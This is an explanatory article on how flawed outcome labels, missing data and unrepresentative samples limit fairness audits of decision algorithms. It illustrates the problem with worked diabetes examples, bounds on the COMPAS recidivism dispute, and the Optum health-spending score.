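# How flawed outcome data and unrepresentative test data limit audits of machine-learning decision systems

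## What an audit measures and how its data can mislead

An audit of a machine-learning decision system measures how accurate the system is and how its decisions or errors differ between groups of people. These systems predict something about a person, and an institution then acts on the prediction. Banks use them to grant loans, employers to screen applicants, hospitals to pick patients for extra care, and courts to decide who waits for trial in jail. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that over 60% of the US population lives in places where courts use such risk scores.

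An auditor may be a regulator, a journalist, an academic or the company that built the system. They all use much the same method: they compare the system's decisions with the facts about each person and count the mistakes in each group. Those facts are hard to get, and auditors usually rely on a record that someone else made for another purpose, about people whom someone else selected. Liu and colleagues consider it rare in practice to have a representative sample or data on the ideal outcome.

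### The table of decisions and outcomes

A hypothetical system reads the health records of 1,000 people and flags those who probably have diabetes. Of the 1,000, 300 have the disease. Whether a person has it is the true outcome, which the system is meant to predict. Each person falls into one of four cells, depending on whether they have diabetes and whether the system flags them.

| | Has diabetes | Does not have diabetes | Total |
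|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 240 (true positives) | 70 (false positives) | 310 |
| Not flagged | 60 (false negatives) | 630 (true negatives) | 690 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

The usual audit rates are shares of a row, a column or the whole table. The selection rate is the share of a group that receives a given decision (here 310 of 1,000, or 31%). Comparing selection rates between groups requires no outcome data. The false positive rate is the share of people without the true outcome whom the system flags (70 of 700, or 10%). The false negative rate is the share of people with the true outcome whom the system does not flag (60 of 300, or 20%). The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people, shown in the top row, who have the true outcome (240 of 310, or about 77%).

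Many systems produce a score that is then converted into a yes-or-no decision. The score is calibrated within a group if it matches how often the outcome occurs among group members with that score. For example, if a calibrated score predicts diabetes, 70% of the group members who score 0.7 have the disease.

One reason to keep several rates is that they serve different points of view, as Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2020) explain in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*. The two error rates matter most to the people being judged, because they compare how the system treats people with the same true outcome. The positive predictive value suits the decision-maker, who sees the flag but does not yet know the outcome. It isn't always possible to satisfy both points of view. If the outcome is more common in one group than in the other and prediction is imperfect, a score cannot both be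 calibrated within each group and give people with the same outcome the same average score in both groups. So a fault in the data that makes diabetes look rarer in one group than it is will tend to produce a difference between the groups on at least one of the audit's measures.

Fairlearn's *Performing a Fairness Assessment* explains how to use this popular open-source package to calculate rates for each group, along with their differences and ratios. The calculation uses three columns of data: the "true" values, the system's predictions, and each person's group. It does not test whether the "true" values are correct. The guide uses a hiring example to warn that users have to establish that the "qualified" label measures what it is meant to measure before they count how many "qualified" candidates a system rejects.

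### True outcomes and recorded outcomes

An auditor rarely has the true outcome, so the audit uses a recorded outcome, or label, as ground truth. A label error occurs when a person's label differs from their true outcome. Often the label records a different thing, called a proxy, such as whether a person was arrested rather than whether they committed an offence.

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies ideas from the social sciences to this problem. Quantities such as socioeconomic status or teacher effectiveness can't be measured directly, so researchers infer them from things they can observe. To do so they use a measurement model, which is a set of assumptions about how the observable thing relates to the hidden one. Even height, which can be measured directly, needs such a model, in which the measured height equals the true height plus an error. If the errors average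 out to zero, averaging enough measurements makes the error negligible. But on dating websites both men and women overstate their height, and men do so more often and by more, so anyone who compares the sexes using dating profiles will overestimate the difference, however many profiles they collect.

Jacobs and Wallach distinguish reliability from validity. A measurement is reliable if it gives the same result when repeated, and valid if it captures the right thing. One New York teacher with 26 years of experience scored 6 out of 100 on a statistical measure of effectiveness and 96 the next year, a jump more plausibly explained by a bad measure than by a change in the teacher. Repeating a measurement cannot establish its validity, because a wrong measure may give stable results. Checking it against a second measure helps only if the second is sound, since two scores that rest on the same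 flawed proxy will agree. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the same framework to language models used as judges, where the label is itself a model's output.

Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, argue that people construct every ground truth by choosing whom or what to observe, which features to note, what categories to allow, and who assigns them. For example, the makers of a widely used mushroom dataset took their data from a field guide and put mushrooms of unknown edibility in with the poisonous ones. Nobody using the data today can tell which those were. In another example, researchers trained a model to sort the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain and got 74% accuracy. When they merged the types into 5 and trained a new model, it reached 92%. Which figure is the right one depends on whether the people choosing a landing site need the finer distinctions.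 The resulting recommendation is to build several ground truths for the same problem and compare the results on each.

Some labels are better than others. A mushroom either poisons people or it doesn't, and merging mushrooms of unknown edibility with the poisonous ones discarded information that a more careful label would have kept. But the argument still applies fully to audits. Somebody decided how many missed payments count as a default, and a different threshold would have given different error rates for the same system.

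### Four faults in audit data

An audit's data can fail in four ways. The recorded outcome may be wrong, or it may be missing for some people. The sample may not match the target population, the people the auditor wants to draw a conclusion about. Or the auditor may not know who belongs to which group.

Wrong labels distort a comparison most when they fall mainly on one group. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of credit histories that count only loans from formal banks. Immigrant communities have often borrowed informally, so their repayments aren't recorded. An auditor can sometimes detect such a pattern without knowing the correct labels. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) tests this on face photographs in which annotators had outlined regions. The researchers deliberately shrank the outlines for one group, then estimated what share of labels were wrong.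 The estimate for that group rose from 3.1% to 9.3% and then to 15.0% as the bias increased, while the other group's stayed near 3%. The method works for moderate bias but weakens as the bias spreads to all of a group's labels, presumably because few correct ones remain for comparison.

Outcomes are often missing for reasons that matter to an audit. For example, a bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, a problem known as selective labels. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) warns that a lender that adjusts its policy until the disparity among accepted applicants disappears may only have hidden the disparity among all applicants.

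A sample is representative if the quantity of interest has the same value in the sample as in the target population, apart from chance differences. Vendors' test data are often unrepresentative because they come from different places and years than those in which a customer will run the system. Processing can also make data unrepresentative. Högberg and colleagues cite public collections of MRI scans whose undocumented processing made the task artificially easy; performance fell by 47% on newly collected scans. The choice of target population also matters, because even a perfect sample of loan applicants cannot reveal discrimination in whom the bank invited to apply.

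Auditors often don't know which group a person belongs to, because the institution doesn't collect that information or isn't allowed to. They then guess the person's race from other information. Suppose a bank refuses 20% of applicants from one group and 30% from another, and one in five people in each guessed group really belongs to the other. The auditor will measure refusal rates of 22% and 28%, a gap of 6 percentage points instead of 10. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) finds that this kind of mixing pulls estimated disparities towards the majority group even when most of the guesses are right. The audit may also show a disparity that doesn't exist if the misclassified people are unusual in a way that affects the decision.

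### Outcomes that nobody can verify

Some of these faults can be fixed with money and effort. A hospital that has only billing data could examine its patients. A tax office could pick cases at random, regardless of their score, and investigate each one to establish the outcome. Other outcomes can't be established by any investigation.

A counterfactual outcome is what would have happened under a decision that nobody took. If a defendant is kept in jail, for example, no record can show whether she would have missed a court date if released. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, treats such outcomes as necessarily unobservable. A randomized experiment can estimate the average outcome under each decision, because chance makes the groups comparable, but it leaves each individual's other outcome unknown. There is also some doubt about whether the missing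 outcome exists at all. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* can be read as saying either that a refused applicant's repayment exists but stays hidden or that it never comes into being.

The other kind is the contested concept. If an employer wants software to find good employees, one manager may mean people with high sales, while another means people who help colleagues and stay for years. An auditor can measure how well the software predicts supervisors' ratings, but no further fact about the employees would show that the ratings identified the good ones. Jacobs and Wallach regard such disputes as disputes about values and ask that people at least state which understanding of the concept they are measuring, which seems to be the most an auditor can do.

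### A false gap from missing diagnoses

Adding a second group of 1,000 people to the diabetes example can show how much damage an ordinary label error does. In both groups, 300 people have the disease, and the system flags 240 of them and 70 of the other 700, so it treats the two groups exactly alike.

In the second group, however, 100 of the people with diabetes never got a diagnosis, perhaps because they seldom see a doctor. The system flagged 80 of those 100. An auditor who works from diagnoses counts all 100 as healthy. The auditor therefore counts 200 people with diabetes, 160 of them flagged, and 800 without it, 150 of them flagged.

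| Rate | First group, complete records | Second group, 100 diagnoses missing |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 31% | 31% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 18.75% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% |
| Positive predictive value | 77.4% | 51.6% |

On these figures, the system appears to raise false alarms almost twice as often in the second group, but 80 of the 150 apparent false alarms there are people who do have diabetes. The records class 800 people in this group as healthy, of whom 700 are healthy and 100 have undiagnosed diabetes. The system flags 10% of the healthy people and 80% of those with diabetes, and the measured false-alarm rate is a weighted average of the two. A system that found more of the undiagnosed people would therefore have a higher measured false-alarm rate and look worse in this audit.

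The missed diagnoses don't affect the selection rate, because it doesn't use outcomes. The measured false negative rate is correct only because the system happened to flag undiagnosed people at the same 80% rate as everyone else with the disease. If it had flagged only 50 of the 100 undiagnosed people, with the totals unchanged, the measured false negative rate would have been 5% instead of 20%.

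### Sampling error and systematic error

A careful auditor will ask whether a gap of 8.75 points could be chance. The standard tool, as OpenIntro's *Inference for comparing two proportions* sets it out, is the standard error of a difference between two rates, which describes how much the difference would vary from one random sample to the next:

SE = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

Here p₁ and p₂ are the measured false positive rates, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people whom the records class as healthy, 700 and 800. The formula requires independent observations, and at least ten flagged and ten unflagged people in each group, which these data easily supply. It gives

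√( 0.10 × 0.90/700 + 0.1875 × 0.8125/800 ) ≈ 0.018, or 1.8 points.

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured gap, from about 5.2 to 12.3 points. The true gap is zero, well outside this interval. The calculation is still correct, because over many samples 95% of such intervals will contain the gap in recorded outcomes, which is about 8.75 points. But the interval doesn't account for the difference between being diagnosed with a disease and having it.

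Collecting more of the same data makes the auditor more certain of a disparity that doesn't exist. With 10,000 people in each group and the same share of missing diagnoses, the interval shrinks to between 7.6 and 9.9 points. With 100,000, it shrinks to between 8.4 and 9.1. Economists distinguish statistical imprecision, which decreases as the sample grows, from identification problems, which remain even in an infinite sample. According to Manski, only better data will reduce identification problems.

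Unrepresentative samples have the same effect. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) gives an extreme example, comparing three surveys with the official count of first COVID-19 vaccinations. A survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week was about as accurate in April 2021 as a simple random sample of fewer than 10 people, and by May its estimate was 17 percentage points too high. A panel of about 1,000 people, recruited by post from a random sample of addresses, had intervals that contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves.

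The error of a survey average equals the product of three quantities: the correlation between a person's answer and whether the survey records it, the square root of (N − n)/n for a sample of n from a population of N, and the standard deviation of the answers. For a sample of 250,000 from a population of 250 million, the square root is about 32. If half the population has been vaccinated, a correlation of just 0.01 then produces an error of 16 percentage points. In India, according to *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, a survey with a median of 25,000 responses had an average error of 37%, compared with 14% for a survey of 2,700. The same formula applies to audit samples.

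### Bounds and sensitivity analysis

Bounds are the lowest and highest values that a quantity can take, given the data and stated assumptions. Suppose an auditor knows whether an outcome occurred for 800 of 1,000 people, and it occurred for 160 of them. It might have occurred for none or all of the other 200, so the true share lies between 16% and 36%. This range is 20 percentage points wide, which equals the share of people whose outcomes are missing. Manski shows that this holds in general. Assuming that the missing people resemble the others would give a single figure, 20%, but the auditor may have no grounds for that assumption. Manski's "law of decreasing credibility" holds that stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible. Weaker assumptions can still limit the possible values. If an auditor of the diabetes system knows that exactly 100 diagnoses are missing in the second group,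 but not whose, the false positive rate there must lie between 7.1% (if the system flagged all 100) and 21.4% (if it flagged none). The first group's rate of 10% falls inside that range, so the auditor cannot say which group has the higher rate, even before allowing for chance.

A sensitivity analysis recomputes a result under increasing amounts of assumed data error to find how much would overturn it. In the diabetes audit, the auditor could assume that the system flags 80% of undiagnosed people and vary how many there are. The second group's false positive rate is 18.75% with no undiagnosed people, 14.7% with 50 and 10% with 100. At about 65, the 95% interval for the gap begins to include zero. The auditor can therefore report that the finding fails if roughly 8% of people recorded as healthy have undiagnosed diabetes, and a doctor who knows the area can judge whether that is likely. The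 result also depends on the kind of error. If the system flags undiagnosed people at the same rate as everyone else without a diagnosis, the false positive rate stays at 18.75% however many undiagnosed people there are. An auditor who tries only one pattern of error may therefore call a result robust when another equally plausible pattern would overturn it.

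## Recidivism scores: arrests recorded in place of offences

Recidivism scores predict whether a defendant will offend again. Police catch only some of the people who reoffend, so auditors use a new arrest as the label and miss the other reoffenders, just as they miss people with undiagnosed diabetes. How much this harms the audit depends on how many reoffenders escape arrest, which group they belong to and what scores they had.

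### The 2016 dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS is a commercial score that the company Northpointe (now Equivant) sells to US courts. It rates defendants from 1 to 10, partly from their answers to a questionnaire. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica audited its use in Broward County, Florida, where officials relied on it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. The reporters matched scores to public criminal records, followed 7,214 people for two years, and treated any score above 4 as a flag. Their counts give these rates:

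| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Recorded rearrest rate | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 63.0% | 59.1% |

ProPublica emphasised error rates, reporting that among people with no new arrest, COMPAS had flagged Black defendants almost twice as often as white ones. Northpointe replied that a flag predicted a new arrest about equally well in both groups, since about six in ten flagged defendants of either race were arrested again.

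Both descriptions fit the same table. No imperfect score could have satisfied both sides, because the rates in any group obey

FPR = r/(1 − r) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

where r is the rearrest rate, FPR and FNR are the two error rates, and PPV is the positive predictive value. The first factor is 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants. If the two groups had the same predictive value and the same false negative rate, the false positive rate would have to be 1.6 times as high for Black defendants.

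ProPublica and Northpointe agreed on the label, since ProPublica based its definition of recidivism on Northpointe's 2009 validation study, which counted arrests that led to a charge. ProPublica's reporters checked 400 random cases and found that 3.75% matched a score to the wrong person's record. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a more serious mistake. ProPublica had dropped people it could not follow for two full years, but had kept those among them who had a new arrest. Correcting this lowers the overall rearrest rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The false positive and false negative rates hardly change, because each is a share of people with the same recorded outcome. If those rates stay fixed, the positive predictive value for all defendants falls from 61% to about 52%.

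### Adding hidden reoffenders to the table

Many readers of the dispute concluded that the error rates were unequal because rearrest rates were unequal, and that a population with equal rates might show no disparity. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) tested this idea. It assumed that enough white defendants had reoffended without being arrested to make the true reoffence rates equal, then calculated the resulting error rates.

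Their analysis assumes that every recorded rearrest reflects a real offence and that police arrested every Black defendant who reoffended. The researchers call both assumptions implausible but adopt them to keep the mathematics simple.

Here α is the share of all white defendants who are hidden reoffenders, meaning that they reoffended but were not arrested for it. It is the sum of α₁, the share who are hidden reoffenders and were flagged, and α₀, the share who are hidden reoffenders and had a low score. Each hidden reoffender moves from a "no reoffence" cell of the table to the "reoffence" cell with the same score.

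| | Recorded share | True share | White defendants, as recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low score, no reoffence | p₀₀ | p₀₀ − α₀ | 0.464 (1,139 people) |
| Flagged, no reoffence | p₀₁ | p₀₁ − α₁ | 0.142 (349) |
| Low score, reoffence | p₁₀ | p₁₀ + α₀ | 0.188 (461) |
| Flagged, reoffence | p₁₁ | p₁₁ + α₁ | 0.206 (505) |

An auditor who assumes a value for α still doesn't know how it divides between α₀ and α₁. The extreme cases, in which either all the hidden reoffenders had flags or none did, give the bounds. With an asterisk for the true rates, they are

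(p₀₁ − α)/(p₀₀ + p₀₁ − α) ≤ FPR* ≤ p₀₁/(p₀₀ + p₀₁ − α)

p₁₀/(p₁₀ + p₁₁ + α) ≤ FNR* ≤ (p₁₀ + α)/(p₁₀ + p₁₁ + α)

p₁₁/(p₀₁ + p₁₁) ≤ PPV* ≤ (p₁₁ + α)/(p₀₁ + p₁₁)

The false positive rate is lowest if everyone who reoffended without a recorded arrest was flagged as high risk, because these people then no longer count as false positives. In that case, the false negative rate is also lowest and the predictive value is highest. Researchers have since automated the derivation of such bounds.

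Setting α to 0.12 raises the white reoffence rate from 39% to 51%, the rate recorded for Black defendants. In this case, 295 of the 2,454 white defendants would have reoffended without being arrested. They would make up nearly a quarter of all white reoffenders, while no Black reoffender would have escaped arrest. The lowest possible false positive rate is then (0.142 − 0.12)/(0.606 − 0.12), or about 4.5%. The next table gives the results for both extremes and for two cases in between.

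| How many of the 295 hidden white reoffenders had flags | False positive rate | False negative rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.3% | 60.0% | 59.1% |
| 69, the same rate as white defendants with no rearrest | 23.5% | 54.5% | 67.2% |
| 154, the same rate as white defendants with a rearrest | 16.3% | 47.7% | 77.2% |
| All 295 | 4.5% | 36.6% | 93.7% |
| Black defendants, as recorded | 44.8% | 28.0% | 63.0% |

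In every row, white defendants have a lower false positive rate than Black defendants and a higher false negative rate. The false negative rates are closest in the row where all 295 hidden reoffenders had flags, at 36.6% for white defendants and 28.0% for Black defendants, and even that gap is about five standard errors wide. So the error-rate gaps remain when the reoffence rates are equal. The false positive gap narrows only if fewer than 69 of the hidden reoffenders had flags, and the false negative gap narrows only if more than 154 did. At least one gap must therefore be wider than recorded, and both are if the number with flags is between 69 and 154.

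A larger α would not easily change which group has the higher false positive rate. To raise the white rate to 45%, about 710 white defendants, all with low scores, would have to have reoffended without being rearrested, and 68% of white defendants would then have reoffended. No value of α closes the false negative gap. Even if all 349 flagged white defendants without a rearrest had reoffended, the white false negative rate would still be 35%.

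Northpointe's defence is much more fragile. If 33 of the 295 hidden reoffenders had been flagged, predictive value would be equal in the two groups, and with any more it would be higher for white defendants. If COMPAS had flagged hidden white reoffenders as often as recorded ones, 77% of flagged white defendants would have reoffended, compared with 63% of flagged Black defendants. COMPAS would then have treated Black defendants more harshly by Northpointe's own measure, because those it flagged would have been less likely to reoffend, on average, than the white defendants it flagged.

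The same uncertainty affects the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not reoffend. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5. Northpointe had cited equal AUCs in its defence, and Fogliato and colleagues also find an AUC of about 0.69 for both races. With α at 0.05, the true AUC for white defendants could be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.76. With α at 0.12, it could be anywhere from 0.51, barely better than chance, to 0.84.

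Knowing α would help, but it can't be determined from the arrest data. The researchers tried two standard ways of estimating the share of reoffenders who stay hidden. One assumes that a person's recorded characteristics completely determine whether they reoffend, and it put the share at about 55% for white defendants and 43% for Black defendants. The other assumes only that some kinds of people are certain to reoffend, and it gave 12% to 18% for white defendants and 7% to 12% for Black defendants. The researchers attribute these results to violated assumptions and poor models.

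### If police also miss Black reoffenders

The assumption that police catch every Black reoffender matters more than the paper's main text suggests. The researchers write that dropping it makes no qualitative difference. This is true of the bounds for each group, which an auditor can calculate separately, but not of the comparison between groups. The researchers acknowledge in the supplement that, without the assumption, the direction of the true gap in false negatives depends on explicit limits on the number of hidden reoffenders in both groups.

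ProPublica's counts can be used to calculate how many hidden reoffenders it would take to close the gaps in error rates between Black and white defendants. Suppose again that 295 white defendants were hidden reoffenders, and that all of them were flagged. The false negative rates would be equal if 257 Black defendants (7%) were also hidden reoffenders and all had low scores. Closing the false positive gap would take the opposite pattern, in which none of the 295 white hidden reoffenders were flagged and about 396 Black defendants (11%) were hidden reoffenders, all of them flagged.

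Both patterns are odd, because COMPAS would have to identify hidden reoffenders of one race well and those of the other not at all. It is more natural to assume that, within each race, hidden and recorded reoffenders have similar scores. The recorded false negative rates of 48% and 28% are then correct however many reoffenders the police missed. If 12% of the defendants in each group were hidden reoffenders, the false positive rates would be about 16% for white defendants and 36% for Black defendants, a gap about as large as the recorded one. The finding of unequal error rates is therefore fairly secure, but it depends on assumptions about both who escapes arrest and how many do.

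Wrongful arrests could also make the recorded false positive rate for Black defendants too low. This would happen if police sometimes arrested Black defendants who had committed no new offence, and COMPAS had flagged those people about as often as other rearrested Black defendants. The true gap between Black and white defendants would then be wider than the recorded one.

### Calibration in Florida and Pennsylvania

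Northpointe's defenders also tested calibration, by comparing the rearrest rates of Black and white defendants with the same score. Fogliato and colleagues repeated the test on the Broward County data, and COMPAS passed with a p-value of 0.49. In the worst case, 20 hidden white reoffenders would be enough to make it fail, if all of them had a score of 8, where the two races already differed most. When the researchers limited how many could share a score, the worst case rose to 30, little more than 1% of the white defendants. Under a simpler test, which checks for the same shift at every score, COMPAS failed for some arrangements of the hidden reoffenders at an α of 0.04 and for every arrangement at 0.07.

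Pennsylvania had the opposite problem. The state's sentencing commission reported that its risk tool seemed to overestimate the risk of white offenders. The researchers did not have the tool, so they built their own from the commission's data on everyone sentenced in the state's criminal courts between 2004 and 2006. They tested it on 55,031 offenders whose records they had held out, and it showed the same fault. At a given score, white offenders had fewer rearrests than Black offenders, and chance could not plausibly explain the difference.

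Adding 1,001 hidden reoffenders among the 31,607 white offenders, about 3% of them, was enough to remove the finding. The records show 13,552 white reoffenders, so the finding would disappear if police had missed 6.9% of the true total. This is a minimum, because the researchers placed the hidden reoffenders where they would do most to even out the rates, with 879 of the 1,001 in the top five of ten score levels. The scores then passed the test with a p-value of only 0.051, which is weak evidence of calibration. Still, an agency that lowered white offenders' scores in response to the original finding would widen the racial gap in scores, when a small difference in the chance of arrest could mean that there had been nothing to correct.

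Calibration can also depend on how long an auditor waits. In *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms*, Han, Greenewald and Shah (2025) reanalysed ProPublica's data by the time from release to rearrest. Soon after release, they found no racial difference among defendants in the same risk category. In the low-risk category, a difference became statistically significant after about nine months and remained when they compared people with identical scores. ProPublica's two-year counts also show a difference, with new arrests for 35% of low-scoring Black defendants and 29% of low-scoring white defendants. Han, Greenewald and Shah suggest that unequal housing, jobs and social support may be responsible, but a moderate difference in the chance of arrest could produce the same pattern. The two-year gap would vanish if 98 of the 1,600 low-scoring white defendants had reoffended without being arrested.

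### Arrests for violent crime

All of these calculations assume that the police miss white offenders more often than Black ones. A later study led by Fogliato, *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021), tested that assumption for violent crime and did not find support for it. Robberies and assaults in police records led to arrest more often when the offender was white. For rape and murder, arrest rates were similar for the two groups.

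Police records leave out unreported crimes, which might change estimates of how often crimes lead to arrest. Fogliato, Kuchibhotla and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Likelihood of Arrest from Police Records*, corrected for this with a national survey that asks people whether they have been victims of crime, what the offender was like and whether the police found out. From 11,145 incidents in the survey, the researchers estimated how likely police were to hear about a crime, given the type of offence, any injury or weapon, the relationship between victim and offender, and other details. They used these estimates to weight each crime in the police records. If police hear about half of all robberies of a certain kind, each recorded robbery of that kind counts as two. Dividing arrests by the weighted number of crimes gives the chance that a crime, reported or not, leads to an arrest.

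| Offence | Arrests per crime, Black offenders | Arrests per crime, white offenders | Odds ratio for white offenders in similar crimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex offences | 5% | 5% | 1.00 |
| Robbery | 9% | 17% | 1.23 |
| Aggravated assault | 25% | 34% | 1.03 |
| Simple assault | 18% | 22% | 1.01 |
| All four | 17% | 21% | not estimated |

The last column compares otherwise similar crimes, and a value of 1 means that race makes no difference to the odds of arrest. Only the robbery figure is statistically distinguishable from 1. Most of the raw gap in assaults therefore comes from differences in the crimes. For example, an arrest is more likely when the victim is the offender's partner.

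An audit of a risk score needs the raw figures, because a missed offence makes the label wrong whatever the reason the police missed it. The adjusted figures are better for judging whether police treat similar crimes alike. In the raw figures, violent offences by Black people go without an arrest slightly more often than those by white people. The evidence isn't strong. The overall rates of 17% and 21% have standard errors of 5 and 7 percentage points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers' checks also showed that their model of arrests was misspecified, and other studies of reported crime have found that Black suspects are more likely to be arrested. Still, these figures give no evidence that police overlook violent offences by white people in particular.

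ProPublica's main finding still holds up well if the error runs the other way. Suppose police catch every white reoffender and miss only Black ones. The false positive gap would close if 502 Black defendants (14%) had reoffended undetected and all of them had been flagged. The false negative gap would close if 718 (19%) had reoffended undetected and none had been flagged. Predictive value, already 4 points higher for Black defendants, would move further from equality with each undetected Black reoffender who had been flagged.

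Hidden reoffenders tend to be people who offend rarely. If each violent offence carries a 20% chance of arrest, someone who commits one has an 80% chance of avoiding arrest, while someone who commits five has a 33% chance. If COMPAS works at all, hidden reoffenders should have lower scores on average than the reoffenders whom police catch, so the actual false negative rates are probably higher than the recorded ones for both races.

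### Drug offences and arrest histories

COMPAS's main score predicts any new misdemeanour or felony, and minor offences make up most arrests. For drug crime, the evidence does support the assumption that police miss more white offenders. Fogliato and colleagues cite surveys in which white Americans were at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, although Black Americans were more than twice as likely to be arrested for doing so. Unlike assaults, which victims report, drug offences are found when police look for them, so where police look affects which offenders they find.

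Speeding is similar, and researchers can measure it without relying on the police. *High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding* (2025) used location data from 222,838 Lyft ride-hailing drivers in Florida. At the same speed, drivers from racial and ethnic minorities were 24% to 33% more likely than white drivers to get a speeding ticket. ProPublica did not count traffic tickets as reoffending, so this bias did not enter its audit, but the study shows that records of an offence can differ by race when the behaviour is the same.

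Arrests also affect the inputs of a risk score, since most such tools use a person's criminal record. Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023), in *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, estimated the effect on four tools in current use, three American and one British. They took 10,000 people from the arrest records of Harris County, Texas, and calculated each person's scores. Among people of the same sex, with similar ages and arrest records, the tools look nearly neutral. Black people's scores were higher than white people's by between 0.5% and 2.8% of each tool's range.

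The researchers then compared the scores of people with similar offences, whether or not those offences had led to arrest. They estimated the number of crimes in each group by dividing its arrests by its arrest rate, the share of crimes that lead to arrest. For example, 20 arrests imply 1,000 crimes if the rate is 2%, but 500 if it is 4%. They took the arrest rates for drugs and drink-driving from a survey in which people admit to their own offences, and those for other crimes from the survey of victims. After subtracting the crimes that people with no arrest record had probably committed, they distributed the remaining unrecorded crimes among the people in the sample. The gap in scores between Black and white people with similar totals of recorded and estimated offences was 4.5 to 11 points.

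Those larger figures depend on invented crime histories, because nobody knows which people in the sample committed the unrecorded crimes. The researchers also applied national arrest rates to a single county. The direction of the change is therefore easier to trust than its size. If police record a larger share of one group's drug offences, people in that group will on average have committed fewer offences than others with the same arrest record. Matching people on arrests hides this difference. Yet *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) reports that evaluators declare many rearrest tools objective because people of the same age, gender and arrest record receive the same prediction.

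Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, draw a stronger conclusion, that adjusting scores for fairness may make them better at predicting actual crime, including violent crime. Critics say such adjustments make scores less accurate and so put the public at risk. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that the critics measure accuracy against biased arrest data. This reply is sound, because a score can become less accurate at predicting arrests without becoming less accurate at predicting offences. But the adjustments would improve predictions of crime only if arrests overstate offences by Black people. They probably do for drug offences. For violent crime, which matters most to public safety, the best available estimates show arrests slightly understating offences by Black people, so the adjustments could make predictions worse.

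## A US health-care algorithm: spending used to stand for illness

Medical bills are an imperfect measure of illness, just as arrest records are of crime, because both also depend on what an institution did. Illness raises spending only if the patient gets treatment. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, a 2019 paper by Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers, Christine Vogeli and Sendhil Mullainathan, audited a commercial system that used future spending as a proxy for future illness. The researchers could test the proxy itself because they had other measures of illness, whereas ProPublica had no record of undetected offences to compare with its arrest data.

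### Equal scores, unequal health

The system, Impact Pro, is a product of Optum, a division of the US health-care company UnitedHealth Group. Hospitals used its risk scores to choose patients for "high-risk care management" programmes, which offer specially trained nurses and extra primary-care visits. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, patients at or above the 97th percentile qualified automatically. Those between the 55th and 96th percentiles could also get a place, depending on their doctor's opinion.

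The researchers had scores, bills and medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of one large health system, and they compared Black and white patients with the same score. NIHCM's *Can We Improve Racial Equity When Targeting Care Management Programs?* reports that, at the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8. At the same score, Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes and kidney failure.

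Of the patients who qualified automatically, 17.7% were Black. The researchers simulated a correction by replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it. They stopped when the next two patients to be swapped were equally ill. By then, 46.5% of those selected were Black.

An auditor who compared only selection rates might instead have concluded that the system favoured Black patients. They made up about 12% of the sample and 17.7% of those selected, so the system picked them at roughly one and a half times the rate of white patients.

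### Why the score passed a check against cost

The score was well calibrated for cost, meaning that Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar bills. An invented example shows how a system can pass this check and still treat equally ill people differently.

Two patients each have diabetes, high blood pressure and kidney disease. The first lives near a clinic, keeps every appointment and has bills of $6,000 a year. The second can't easily take time off work, misses some appointments and has bills of $4,500. Suppose this pattern holds across their two groups, and a hospital offers extra help to anyone with a predicted bill of at least $6,000.

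| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Annual bill per illness | $2,000 | $1,500 |
| Predicted bill for a patient with three illnesses | $6,000 | $4,500 |
| Does that patient get extra help? | Yes | No |
| Actual bill of a patient with a predicted bill of $6,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Illnesses needed to qualify | 3 | 4 |

Because the algorithm in this example predicts every bill correctly, an auditor who treats a bill of $6,000 or more as the true outcome will find false positive and false negative rates of zero in both groups. Yet people in the second group must have four illnesses to get the help that people in the first group get with three.

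In the real data, care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, according to a news report stored in the AI Incident Database. Everyone in the sample had insurance, but insurance doesn't provide transport, childcare or a doctor the patient trusts. Morse's *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm* describes a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or white doctors. Those with Black doctors accepted more of the recommended preventive care. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reports that Black patients' bills also tended to include more emergency treatment, such as for complications of diabetes.

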